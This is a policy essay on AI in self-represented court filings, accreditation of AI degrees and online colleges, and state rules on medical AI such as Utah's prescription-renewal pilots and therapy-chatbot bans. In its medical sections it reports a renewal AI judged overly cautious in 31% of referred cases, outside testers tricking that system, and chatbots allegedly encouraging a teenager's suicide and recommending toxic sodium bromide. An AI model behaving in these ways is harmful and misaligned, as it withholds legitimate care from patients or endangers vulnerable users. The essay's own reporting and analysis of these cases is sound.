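Many people already use chatbots to help with court filings. Kalish cites two recent studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18% of filings by people who represent themselves, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Programs that detect AI writing make mistakes, and they cannot tell a person who asked a chatbot to correct her grammar from one who asked it for a legal strategy. The studies do not show whether people who use chatbots win more often.

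The critics are right about a tenant who would otherwise go to court with nothing prepared, because a ban would remove the only help available. Their argument does not cover Dela Torre, who had a lawyer and preferred the chatbot's answer. It also leaves out the opposing party's costs. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns businesses to expect the cost of fighting frivolous or defective lawsuits, and a landlord or former spouse with little money could face the same bills.

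## Universities and accreditors: electrical engineering, computer science and online degrees

Many of the lawyers, doctors and engineers who will work with AI for most of their careers are at university now, so it matters how quickly universities change what they teach. A university can open a new course soon after a technology appears, but its existing courses change more slowly because each teacher largely decides what goes into them. Accreditors, who approve colleges and courses, have usually acted last.

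### New degrees and their approval

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began teaching electrical engineering in 1882, the year Edison's Pearl Street power station opened, and Cornell followed in 1883. Neither needed an accreditor's approval, because nobody yet accredited engineering courses. Universities took longer to set up computer science departments. Purdue University founded the first in the United States in October 1962, eight years after General Electric computerised its payroll, and the department at first taught mainly graduate students.

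State licensing boards wanted a common list of approved engineering degrees so that they would not have to judge each candidate's degree themselves. In 1932 the boards' national council joined six engineering societies to found the Engineers' Council for Professional Development, which later became ABET. It accredited its first degrees in 1936. In the mid-1980s the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society created a separate accreditor for computing, which accredited its first degrees in 1986 and later became part of ABET.

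| Subject | First American degree course or department | Accreditation in the subject begins | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical engineering | 1882 (MIT) | 1936 | 54 |
| Computer science | 1962 (Purdue) | 1986 | 24 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2018 (Carnegie Mellon, bachelor's degree) | Fall 2027, as planned | 9 |

The gap between a subject's first degree and its accreditation shrank partly because accreditors already existed. Electrical engineering waited 54 years for accreditation, largely because the United States had no engineering accreditor before 1932. By the time Carnegie Mellon opened its AI degree, ABET had a routine for adding a subject that involved a draft, a comment period and a series of votes.

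The waits probably did little harm, because employers could judge graduates for themselves. Accreditation is still optional for computer science departments, and Stanford's computer science degree is not accredited. Accreditation matters more where it makes a licence easier to get, as it did for software engineers in Texas.

Students respond to the job market without help from accreditors, but with a delay. American colleges awarded about 59,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2003–04, about 38,000 five years later and nearly 105,000 in 2020–21. The 2003–04 peak came four years after the dot-com crash of 2000 because many of those graduates had chosen their subject before the crash.

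Conzelmann, Hemelt and colleagues (2023), in *Skills, Majors, and Jobs*, measured how colleges respond to employer demand by combining online job advertisements with data on where each college's graduates live. When demand for graduates in a subject rose by 10%, colleges awarded about 13% more degrees in it, and the response generally grew over time. Staff who were not on the tenure track, who tend to teach older material, did part of the extra teaching.

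### How far courses lag behind research

In *The Education-Innovation Gap*, Biasi and Ma (2022) measured how closely American courses follow current research. They collected about 1.7 million syllabuses from 767 four-year colleges, dated 1998 to 2018, and the titles, abstracts and keywords of some 20 million articles in leading journals.

For each syllabus, they counted the words that appeared in a dictionary of academic keywords. They gave more weight to terms that were rare in documents up to the syllabus's date, so "machine learning" got a high weight in a syllabus from the early 2000s. Topics that nearly every course covers had little effect on a course's score.

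They then calculated how similar the syllabus was to articles published 13 to 15 years earlier and to articles published one to three years earlier. The education-innovation gap is the first figure divided by the second, times 100, so a higher number means older content. A syllabus that scored 0.019 for similarity to the older articles and 0.020 for the recent ones would have a gap of 95. A 2020 course that taught Visual Basic, an older programming language, would have a larger gap than one that taught Julia, a newer language.

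The average gap was 95.3, so the typical syllabus was slightly closer to recent research than to older work. Courses varied widely. To move a syllabus from the 75th percentile, among the more dated, to the 25th, a teacher would have to replace at least half of its academic terms. Differences between groups of colleges and teachers were much smaller.

| Comparison | Difference in the gap | Roughly how much of a syllabus that represents |
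|---|---|---|
| Most selective colleges against non-selective ones | 0.84 | 8% |
| Assistant professors against lecturers and other staff off the career track | 0.8 | 7% |
| Research-intensive universities against other colleges | 0.2 | 2% |
| A course after a new teacher takes over, against the same course before | 0.1 | 2% |

Colleges with poorer students, or with larger shares of Black and Hispanic students, taught older material. This was still true after Biasi and Ma adjusted for students' admission test scores, so colleges were probably not just matching the material to their students' ability. But the college accounted for only about 2% of the variation between syllabuses, and the teacher for 25%. Students at almost any college will therefore take some courses close to current research and others far from it.

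Courses changed little while the same person taught them, then moved closer to current research in the year someone new took over. Biasi and Ma conclude that teachers who keep a course for many years tend not to update it. The improvement under a new teacher was very small, however, so a university would gain little by waiting for its older teachers to retire. Assistant professors, who had trained most recently, taught the most current material, while full professors' courses were nearly as dated as those of lecturers.

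Biasi and Ma found that students at colleges with more current courses did better, but that other factors accounted for most of the difference. A college whose courses were more current by one standard deviation, equivalent to about 10% of a syllabus, had a graduation rate 5 percentage points higher. After they adjusted for selectivity, spending, parents' income and other factors, the advantage fell to 0.7 points. Median earnings ten years later were 0.9% higher. They do not claim that current courses caused either result.

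A syllabus also may not show everything a course teaches, since a lecturer can discuss a new tool without listing it. Research articles differ from professional practice, so a course could follow the latest papers while its students learned on software that employers had abandoned. The sample covers about 5% of all courses and leaves out colleges that teach mainly online.

ABET's rules name broad topics and leave the choice of courses to the college. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) require engineering degrees to use "modern engineering tools", so a department can replace its software without asking ABET. The drawback is that a department can also leave its courses unchanged for years, as long as ABET's visitors accept that the tools are modern. Requiring specific tools to make courses keep up would probably backfire, though. If ABET had required Visual Basic in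 the 1990s, colleges would have had to go on teaching it until a committee removed the requirement.

### The rule that kept online colleges out of student aid

Access to federal student aid determined which online colleges could grow. Many American students pay for college partly with federal grants and loans, so a college that cannot accept them struggles to compete.

Congress first restricted federal student aid because of correspondence schools, which mailed lessons and exams to students who worked alone and seldom heard from a teacher. New America's *The Cautionary Tale of Correspondence Schools* (2018) traces them back to the GI Bill, the law that paid for veterans' education after the Second World War. A school could collect public money for the students it enrolled even if many learned little. According to the Congressional Research Service, by the early 1990s the press was reporting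 abuses, particularly at for-profit schools, and defaulted loans were costing the government more. About 22% of borrowers who began repaying federal student loans in 1990 defaulted within two years.

In 1992 Congress barred a college from federal aid if more than half its courses were by correspondence, or if at least half its students took such courses. It also cut off schools with high student loan default rates. According to New America's *After Intervention*, 860 for-profit schools closed between 1993 and 1997, and news reports of abuse became less common. The 50% rules cannot be credited with all of these closures, because the default-rate penalty began at the same time.

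Hardly any college taught over the internet in 1992, but the law on student aid covered online courses anyway. Once online and correspondence courses together made up half of a college's courses, the government treated the online ones as correspondence. A conventional university could therefore offer many online courses and keep its student aid, while a college that taught only online could not get any. The Los Angeles Times' *Online Students’ Server Is Down When It Comes to Financial Aid* reported in 2001 that a law meant to stop fraud was denying aid to students at reputable online colleges.

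Congress had already begun to test looser rules in 1998, when it created a demonstration programme that exempted selected colleges from some of the aid rules. Sixteen colleges received waivers of the 50% rules, and fourteen received another that relaxed the rules on how long a course must last and how many hours of teaching counted as a week. By 2005 the programme had 24 colleges. Enrolment at the eight that had taken part throughout grew almost eightfold, to more than 63,000.

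The Education Department concluded from the trial that loosening the restrictions would have few bad effects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that fraud and abuse would probably increase unless the government also held colleges' managers to account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distance Education and Title IV of the Higher Education Act*. The trial could not settle the question because colleges in it knew that the department was watching them and could withdraw their waivers, whereas companies that entered the market after a general repeal would have much less to fear.

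President Bush signed the repeal on February 8, 2006, and it took effect on July 1 (Frembes, *The Deficit Reduction Act*, 2006). An earlier official estimate was that dropping the limits would cost $697 million over ten years. The limits still apply to correspondence courses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Institutional Eligibility for Participation in Title IV Student Financial Aid Programs* (2019). A course must include "regular and substantive" interaction between teachers and students to count as online teaching.

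### What happened after the repeal

Ashford University is an example of what the critics had feared. In 2005 Bridgepoint Education, a company, bought a Catholic college in Clinton, Iowa, that had a few hundred students, and renamed it Ashford. The purchase included the college's accreditation, which a new college would have needed years to earn. By 2010 Ashford had more than 75,000 students, nearly all of them online. A Senate committee found that 84% of the students who began two-year degrees there in 2008–09 had left without one by the autumn of 2010.

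In 2022 a California judge ordered Ashford and its parent company to pay $22.4 million for misleading students about costs and careers. In January 2025 the Education Department cancelled $4.5 billion in loans owed by more than 260,000 former students. That is more than six times the official estimate of what the whole repeal would cost. The figures are not directly comparable, because the estimate covered extra aid payments and the cancellation covered loans over a longer period, but the estimate missed the largest cost.

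Online courses also had worse results than classroom teaching for some students. *Virtual Classrooms* (Bettinger, Fox and colleagues, 2017) compared online and classroom versions of the same courses at DeVry University, a large for-profit college. Students who took a course online earned grades 0.44 points lower on a four-point scale and were less likely to stay enrolled. To separate the effect of the online format from differences between the students who chose it, the study used changes in which courses each student's local campus offered in person. The result applies best to students like DeVry's, many of whom had weak academic records.

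Online teaching has worked well for other students. In 2014 Georgia Tech began an online master's degree in computer science that cost about $7,000, a fraction of the price on campus. In *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?*, Goodman, Melkers and Pallais (2019) compared applicants just above and just below the grade cut-off for admission. Most of those who narrowly missed admission did not enrol elsewhere, so the degree reached people who would not otherwise have studied for one. The paper estimated that the programme would raise the number of Americans earning master's degrees in computer science each year by at least 7%.

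The 50% rules would not have stopped Georgia Tech, because most of its courses are still on campus, but they stopped companies from building a college around federal aid and online enrolment alone. The rules were crude and also shut out some good colleges, but Congress removed them without adding a comparable check.

The interaction requirement has proved hard to enforce. In 2017 the Education Department's inspector general found that many courses at Western Governors University, a low-cost non-profit online college, gave students too little contact with teachers, and recommended that the university repay about $713 million. The department rejected the recommendation in 2019. Existing accreditors were not a reliable check either. The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools approved campuses of Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute, two for-profit chains that collapsed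 in 2015 and 2016 and left tens of thousands of students with debts.

### What accreditors require about AI

ABET plans to apply its first rules on AI degrees from fall 2027, according to CSAB (2026), the society that represents computing within ABET. ABET released a draft for comment on October 24, 2025 (ABET, *Proposed Changes*). Its computing commission approved the rules in July 2026, and a final vote was due on November 6 (CSAB 2026).

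CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) sets out requirements for any computing degree with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or a similar term in its title. Students must take at least 42 credit hours of AI and computing (about a third of a typical American degree) and nine of mathematics and statistics. Required topics include machine learning, data engineering, the infrastructure that AI systems run on, and "secure, ethical, and responsible AI". Students must also study at least one field in which people apply AI.

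A second proposal, which would affect far more students, would require every accredited computing degree to teach techniques and tools "including the responsible use of artificial intelligence". According to CSAB, it is open for comment for a year, and ABET will decide in fall 2027. If it follows the same timetable as the AI degree rules, it will take effect in fall 2028, nearly six years after the release of ChatGPT. The present wording already requires the tools "necessary for computing practice", so a department that ignores AI may be in breach of it now, but the new phrase would make the requirement explicit.

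ABET has asked for less in other areas. Its general rules for engineering degrees in 2026–27 do not mention AI, and it says in a separate statement that it "will not prescribe whether or how" colleges govern the use of AI. In its own work, ABET does not allow AI to replace human judgement. A college that uses AI to prepare for an ABET review should disclose this and must vouch for the accuracy of the result.

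Business schools have had general rules and medical schools have had voluntary advice. AACSB, the main American accreditor of business schools, adopted standards in 2020 that expect students to become adept with "current and emerging technologies". This wording is broad enough to cover ChatGPT, which was released two years later, but a school could also meet it with a course on spreadsheets and databases. In 2025 the Association of American Medical Colleges published voluntary principles for using AI in medical education. COBIS, an association of British schools abroad, went further in November 2026 and now wants the schools it accredits to begin teaching pupils AI literacy and to train their staff, according to Tes (2026).

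Australia's university regulator acted sooner than any of them and focused on cheating. In June 2024, 19 months after ChatGPT's release, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency asked every university and college to submit a plan for protecting its degrees from misuse of AI, and let them choose the methods. American accreditors could have asked for a similar plan without rewriting their standards, since a plan does not commit anyone to a particular tool or topic.

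In October 2026 the US Education Department issued regulations, due to take effect the following July, that require accreditors to consider colleges' policies on academic freedom and "intellectual diversity". The rules also make it easier for new accreditors to win federal recognition, according to Spitalniak (2026), in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*. Applicants will no longer need two years of activity and can qualify by other means, such as having standards and procedures in place and an application from at least one college or course.

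More competition could reduce the professions' influence over their own schools. Blake (2026), in *How Will Trump’s New Rule Change Programmatic Accreditation?*, reports that policy experts largely agree that trade groups have too much influence over some accreditors, which makes degrees longer and more expensive. American physical therapists, for example, now need a doctorate because their accreditor stopped approving shorter courses. The experts disagree about whether the new regulations will help.

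A new accreditor might also approve AI-based teaching that older ones would resist. But colleges pay the accreditors that judge them and could choose the most lenient one, as hospitals and surgeons could during the rush into laparoscopy. Ashford's history suggests that, for the first few years, the department should closely watch the colleges that new accreditors approve and check how many of their students finish and repay their loans.

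### Students, courses and exams

Many students used generative AI without waiting for these decisions. In a survey of 1,041 British undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute, published in February 2025, 88% said they had used it for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Only 18% said they had put AI-written text directly into their work, so most users, by their own account, were asking for explanations, summaries or ideas. Only 36% had received help from their university in developing AI skills.

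New courses appeared well before the accreditors' rules. The University of Maryland will launch two bachelor's degrees in AI, one technical and one on its human side (*UMD to Launch 2 Bachelor's Degrees Exploring Technical, Human Dimensions of AI*, 2026). The Rochester Institute of Technology says it opened its own AI bachelor's degree in fall 2026, a year before ABET's rules are due to apply.

Some departments also began to teach programming with AI. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (Geng, Denny and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 advanced university courses that dealt explicitly with generative AI in software engineering. It used only public syllabuses, so the true number is higher. But if Biasi and Ma are right that long-standing courses change little, most computing students will encounter these tools in a new optional course before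 their required courses cover them.

A few universities have made AI compulsory for students in every subject. In December 2025 Purdue's trustees voted to require "AI working competency" of all undergraduates who enter its main campus from fall 2026. The vote came three years after ChatGPT's release and at least two years before ABET's rule for computing students is likely to take effect. Purdue's requirement also applies to students in fields that ABET does not cover, such as history and nursing.

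Rules on cheating still differ between classrooms. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026), a study of 36,357 syllabuses from a public university in the American Midwest, treats each section of a course separately because sections may have different teachers and policies. Two students taking the same economics course in the same term may therefore face different rules on AI, though their transcripts will show the same course title.

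Many teachers returned to supervised exams. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that sales of "blue books", the paper booklets that American students write exams in, had risen over two academic years by more than 30% at Texas A&M, nearly 50% at the University of Florida and 80% at Berkeley. In 2025 the University of Sydney adopted a system in which students sit some supervised assessments, to show what they can do alone, and may generally use AI in the rest.

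There is a good reason to keep some exams free of AI. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) argues that people can check an AI system's work only if they know the subject deeply, and that they gain this knowledge by doing the work themselves. It cites an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which people did better at a task with AI but lost the advantage when they had to work without it. It also argues that firms save money by replacing junior staff with AI while relying on experts other firms have trained, so a whole profession could run short of people able to check AI's work.

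Lovett presents the shortage as a prediction, and nobody has observed it yet. The prediction also assumes that AI will still need human checks. If AI does not, universities will have less reason to protect unaided skill. But a student who starts a professional degree in 2026 will work into the 2060s, and a university that stops testing unaided skill will find it hard to restore if the prediction proves right. ABET's proposed phrase, "responsible use of artificial intelligence", does not settle whether departments must protect that skill. A department could satisfy the phrase either by teaching students to find errors in AI-written code by hand or by giving a lecture on the university's AI policy.

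## AI in medicine: prescribing pilots, therapy bans and proposals to license machines

American states had to decide whether to let AI do some of health professionals' work. Utah relaxed its licensing rules so that companies could test software that prescribes drugs, while seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026. State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 22 states had enacted 33 of them by the end of July, according to the consultancy Manatt Health (cited in Tanner 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

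### Utah relaxes its licensing rules

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run a regulatory sandbox for AI in any industry. A company tells the office which state rule blocks its product. If the office and the agency that enforces the rule both approve, they sign an agreement that relaxes the rule for that product for up to 12 months. The office can extend an agreement twice and can cancel it at any time, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office cannot waive federal law.

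The office's first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a company whose free chatbot had been answering health questions since September 2023 and which wanted to use AI to renew prescriptions. A pharmacist can dispense any refills included in a prescription, but once these run out, a licensed prescriber usually has to authorise more. Mello points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that doctors do this work unpaid when patients ask by email, and that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time.

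Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, and the state announced the service on January 6, 2026. The signed text, published as the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), contains two main waivers. The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to treat the AI's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor for relying on the AI if the doctor is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient.

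The second waiver weakens one of the state's main reassurances to the public. The office says a licensed physician's name is on every prescription, so "there is an accountable practitioner behind every order". Patients can still sue that doctor or Doctronic, but the state has given up its power to discipline the doctor for trusting the software.

### How Doctronic handles a request

A patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside service. Doctronic must tell them that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data, and how to complain to the state. The patient then photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, checks the name, and searches Surescripts, a national prescription network, for anything more recent. If the dose or schedule has changed, a doctor licensed in Utah takes over.

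The chatbot next asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illness, and any laboratory tests that the drug requires. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any stage. Pharmacists can see that a prescription came from an AI system and ask one of Doctronic's doctors about it.

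The software may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The original list had about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure and depression, contraceptives, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The office has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

Human review loosens in three phases. The agreement required a doctor to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every decision after the prescription had gone out, and from then on they would review 5–10% of renewals each month. The office later tightened the first phase. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to the second phase. The change is sensible because 250 correct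 renewals of blood-pressure pills would be little evidence of how well the system handles antidepressants.

### Does a doctor still approve every renewal?

Press reports have differed on whether the chatbot in Utah's pilot renews prescriptions without a doctor. Constantin (2026) wrote in July, in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, that it did. The state had encouraged this reading by calling the system "autonomous AI" in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026).

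The state's later documents show that a doctor or other licensed practitioner was still approving every renewal. In April the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a licensed physician reviewed each one before it went to a pharmacy. A status report from about the same time, on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, said the pilot was still in its first phase, and Tanner reported the same on November 4. The office's list of changes to the agreement includes the stricter test for entering the second phase but doesn't mention any group of drugs passing it. The agreement's first year ended in October, so the state has presumably extended it.

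In the pilot's first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. Doctors thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it referred instead of approving.

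Those figures imply that the AI recommended a renewal neither doctor would support in about 2% of all requests and was too cautious in about 9%. But Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, the sample was small, and only the disagreements went to a second doctor, whose opinion could only raise the agreement rate. The office has since started an independent review.

The state reported no serious safety incidents in about the first three months, and Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses. The office had little evidence of benefits because it had left most of the work of measuring them for later phases.

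### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state recommending that it suspend the pilot immediately. They said they had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that each renewal calls for a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without one could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Radiologists had used a similar argument to gain control of X-rays, saying that reading an image was diagnosis.

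The state refused the next day. It said that doctors were reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It also reminded members that the board was advisory and should have agreed its letter in a public meeting. Boards in other states had fought new services for years, but Utah's board had no power to stop the pilot.

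The board compared the AI with how a careful doctor should handle a renewal, while Doctronic compared it with clinicians who, according to its proposal, often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is the usual practice, asking patients a list of questions every 90 days could be an improvement. Neither letter included figures on how often ordinary renewals go wrong, which would settle the matter. Doctors earn little or nothing from most renewals, so self-interest does not explain the board's objection very well.

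The doctors' more specific worry is that the software will miss relevant medical information. The American College of Physicians wrote that a renewal decision may depend on laboratory results, other illnesses and how the patient has changed, and that a renewal request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition. Lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug on Doctronic's list, can raise potassium to dangerous levels. A patient may truthfully tell the chatbot that she had a blood test last month without knowing that the result was abnormal.

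In May the office considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's medical records. It weighed the advantages of access against the information that American clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. Slides prepared for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, later listed better health-record requirements among the improvements to the pilot.

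A critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch and was mostly accepting the company's word. Doctronic's main evidence was a study by its own scientists of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. That study tested diagnosis of new complaints, while the pilot covers renewals of long-term drugs for people who already have a diagnosis. A trial in which doctors checked the AI's renewals but sent none to a pharmacy would have provided better evidence without needing a waiver. But the first phase exposes patients to little more risk than such a trial would, as long as the doctors do not simply approve whatever the AI recommends.

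The board did gain some influence. It now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and sees medical proposals before approval. The office will also send new proposals to outside evaluators.

### New prescriptions for acne

On October 5, 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health can diagnose acne and issue a first prescription, rather than only renew one a doctor has already chosen. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

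Nolla's software may prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin (Accutane), which can cause severe birth defects. It must turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Patients can speak to a doctor by video at any hour for free.

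A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a sample. The office adds that two independent Utah doctors must approve each early prescription. To move to the second stage, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing. After a severe reaction or a critical fault, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full review.

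Utah also has a pilot, run by Legion Health, for renewing some psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes the pilot's thresholds.

| Pilot | Cases a clinician approves in advance | Agreement needed to loosen review | Next stage | Long-term check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals for chronic conditions | 250 patients at first; now 250 prescriptions per drug group | No figure in the original agreement | 1,000 patients, all reviewed afterwards | 5–10% of renewals each month |
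| Legion Health, psychiatric renewals | 250 requests | More than 98% | 1,000 cases, all reviewed afterwards, with 99% agreement | Sampling, and audits after incidents |
| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | 100 patients | At least 95% | Reviewed afterwards up to the 500th patient | A sample, at least 10% |

Neither Doctronic's 91% agreement nor the 97% after second opinions would have passed Legion's test. The companies may not count agreement in the same way, but the difference shows why a threshold should be set before a pilot begins.

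The stages resemble the supervised first operations that New York asked of surgeons in 1992, but a few hundred cases can reveal only common errors. If doctors find no serious mistakes in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by a standard statistical rule, or about 1.2% with 250 patients. That level of testing may be acceptable for acne creams, where most harm is irritated skin, but it is weak assurance for a blood thinner. A company can also change its software after the test, while a surgeon keeps the skill he has shown. Doctronic promises regular updates in its proposal but does not say that a changed system must go back to the first phase.

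Nolla's agreement is stricter about liability than Doctronic's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim responsibility for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's output causes. Doctronic's original agreement preserved patients' right to sue but did not mention the terms of service, where companies often try to limit that right.

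### Bans on AI therapy

Nevada and Illinois were among the first states to restrict AI therapy, both in the summer of 2025. Nevada's law, AB 406, bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, or offering one specifically programmed to do so. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, billing and managing records, provided they check the results.

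Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act goes further by regulating how therapists use AI. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically, make treatment decisions on its own, or detect a client's emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. It may also help with notes and paperwork, though a client must consent in writing before the therapist uses it on a recorded or transcribed session. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

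Pennsylvania has acted against chatbots that claimed to hold a licence. This is a narrower target than AI therapy, and violations are easier to prove because the false claim appears in the transcript and nobody has to decide where conversation ends and therapy begins. But this approach doesn't cover chatbots that give the same advice without claiming a licence.

Utah chose to regulate therapy chatbots rather than ban them. A 2025 law, HB 452, requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies may do with users' personal information. The state office says clear standards also gave companies a defined way to offer the chatbots.

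If therapy chatbots work, banning them denies people a useful treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms fell significantly more among those who used it for four weeks than among those on a waiting list. Dartmouth reported that depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average. The trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist, and staff watched the conversations and could step in. Illinois's law makes no exception for a company that could show similar results, so it blocks effective therapy chatbots along with bad ones. A rule that required trial evidence, as drug law does, would have distinguished between them.

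### Proposals to license AI as a practitioner

Utah's slides for its medical board list four long-term ways to regulate medical AI. One is to license it much like a physician. Under that option, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. The other three would keep AI under a collaborating doctor, require structured trials, or monitor a system throughout its life for errors and bias.

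The Cicero Institute, a think tank in Texas, has drafted a model state law that would give AI systems provisional licences and set rules on liability. If a state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the system would be approved by default. The deadline would keep boards from blocking a competitor by doing nothing. But Utah's office, which is keen on AI, had about 40 new proposals to evaluate when it asked the medical board for help. With a 90-day limit, a small office could approve the most complicated applications because it had not had time to read them. Default approval would be safer if it covered only a supervised first phase, like Doctronic's, and the state had to approve each later phase.

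The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the FDA authorised the system and the state permitted it by statute. The bill would close a gap in the legal basis for Utah's pilots. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A later administration could reverse that position.

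The American Medical Association argues that only people can be licensed. As with legal chatbots, the threat of discipline cannot deter software. But suspending an AI system's licence would stop it from treating anyone, whereas suspending a careless doctor protects only that doctor's patients. Because the same software would treat every patient, a mistake in it could also affect all of them before anyone noticed.

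The association's position also does not keep AI from prescribing. In Utah's later phases, a doctor who has never met the patient would put their name on prescriptions that the software had approved. If one doctor's name covers thousands of decisions, and the state has agreed not to discipline that doctor for relying on the AI, the human licence gives patients little protection. Licensing the system would at least test the software that makes the decisions and set grounds for suspending it. The company should still have to carry insurance and pay for harm, because the software cannot pay damages itself.

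If states licensed AI, companies would also face telemedicine's problem of needing a separate licence in each state. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, told Tanner that companies faced with 50 sets of rules may decide that smaller states are "not worth it". Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Texas and Wyoming have sandboxes similar to Utah's.

### What patients and clinicians already do

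The pilots cover far fewer people than general chatbots do. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day used ChatGPT for health questions. In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 and found that 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, rising to 22% among those aged 18 to 21. About 93% of the users said the advice had helped, though people cannot always tell whether advice is good or just agreeable.

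A chatbot that can identify a medical problem does not necessarily help its user do so. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Bean and colleagues, reports a British experiment in which 1,298 people read descriptions of medical problems and were asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. The chatbots named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the cases directly. People using the same chatbots named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people using their usual methods, such as a search engine. Some users left out important details, and others missed the right answer when the chatbot gave it. The models dated from 2024, and today's are much better at asking follow-up questions. The study is still a reason to test medical chatbots with real patients as well as on written cases.

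The evidence of harm consists mostly of individual cases. Doctors reported in 2025 that a 60-year-old man had spent three months replacing table salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic, after consulting ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet. He arrived at hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

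That estimate does not show that ChatGPT harms these people, since many would have had the same thoughts without it and some may have found help through it. Nobody has good figures for how many people chatbots have prompted to see a doctor in time, or how many they have kept from seeing one. Case reports and lawsuits record failures, but someone who went to hospital because a chatbot recognised a stroke has little reason to tell a regulator.

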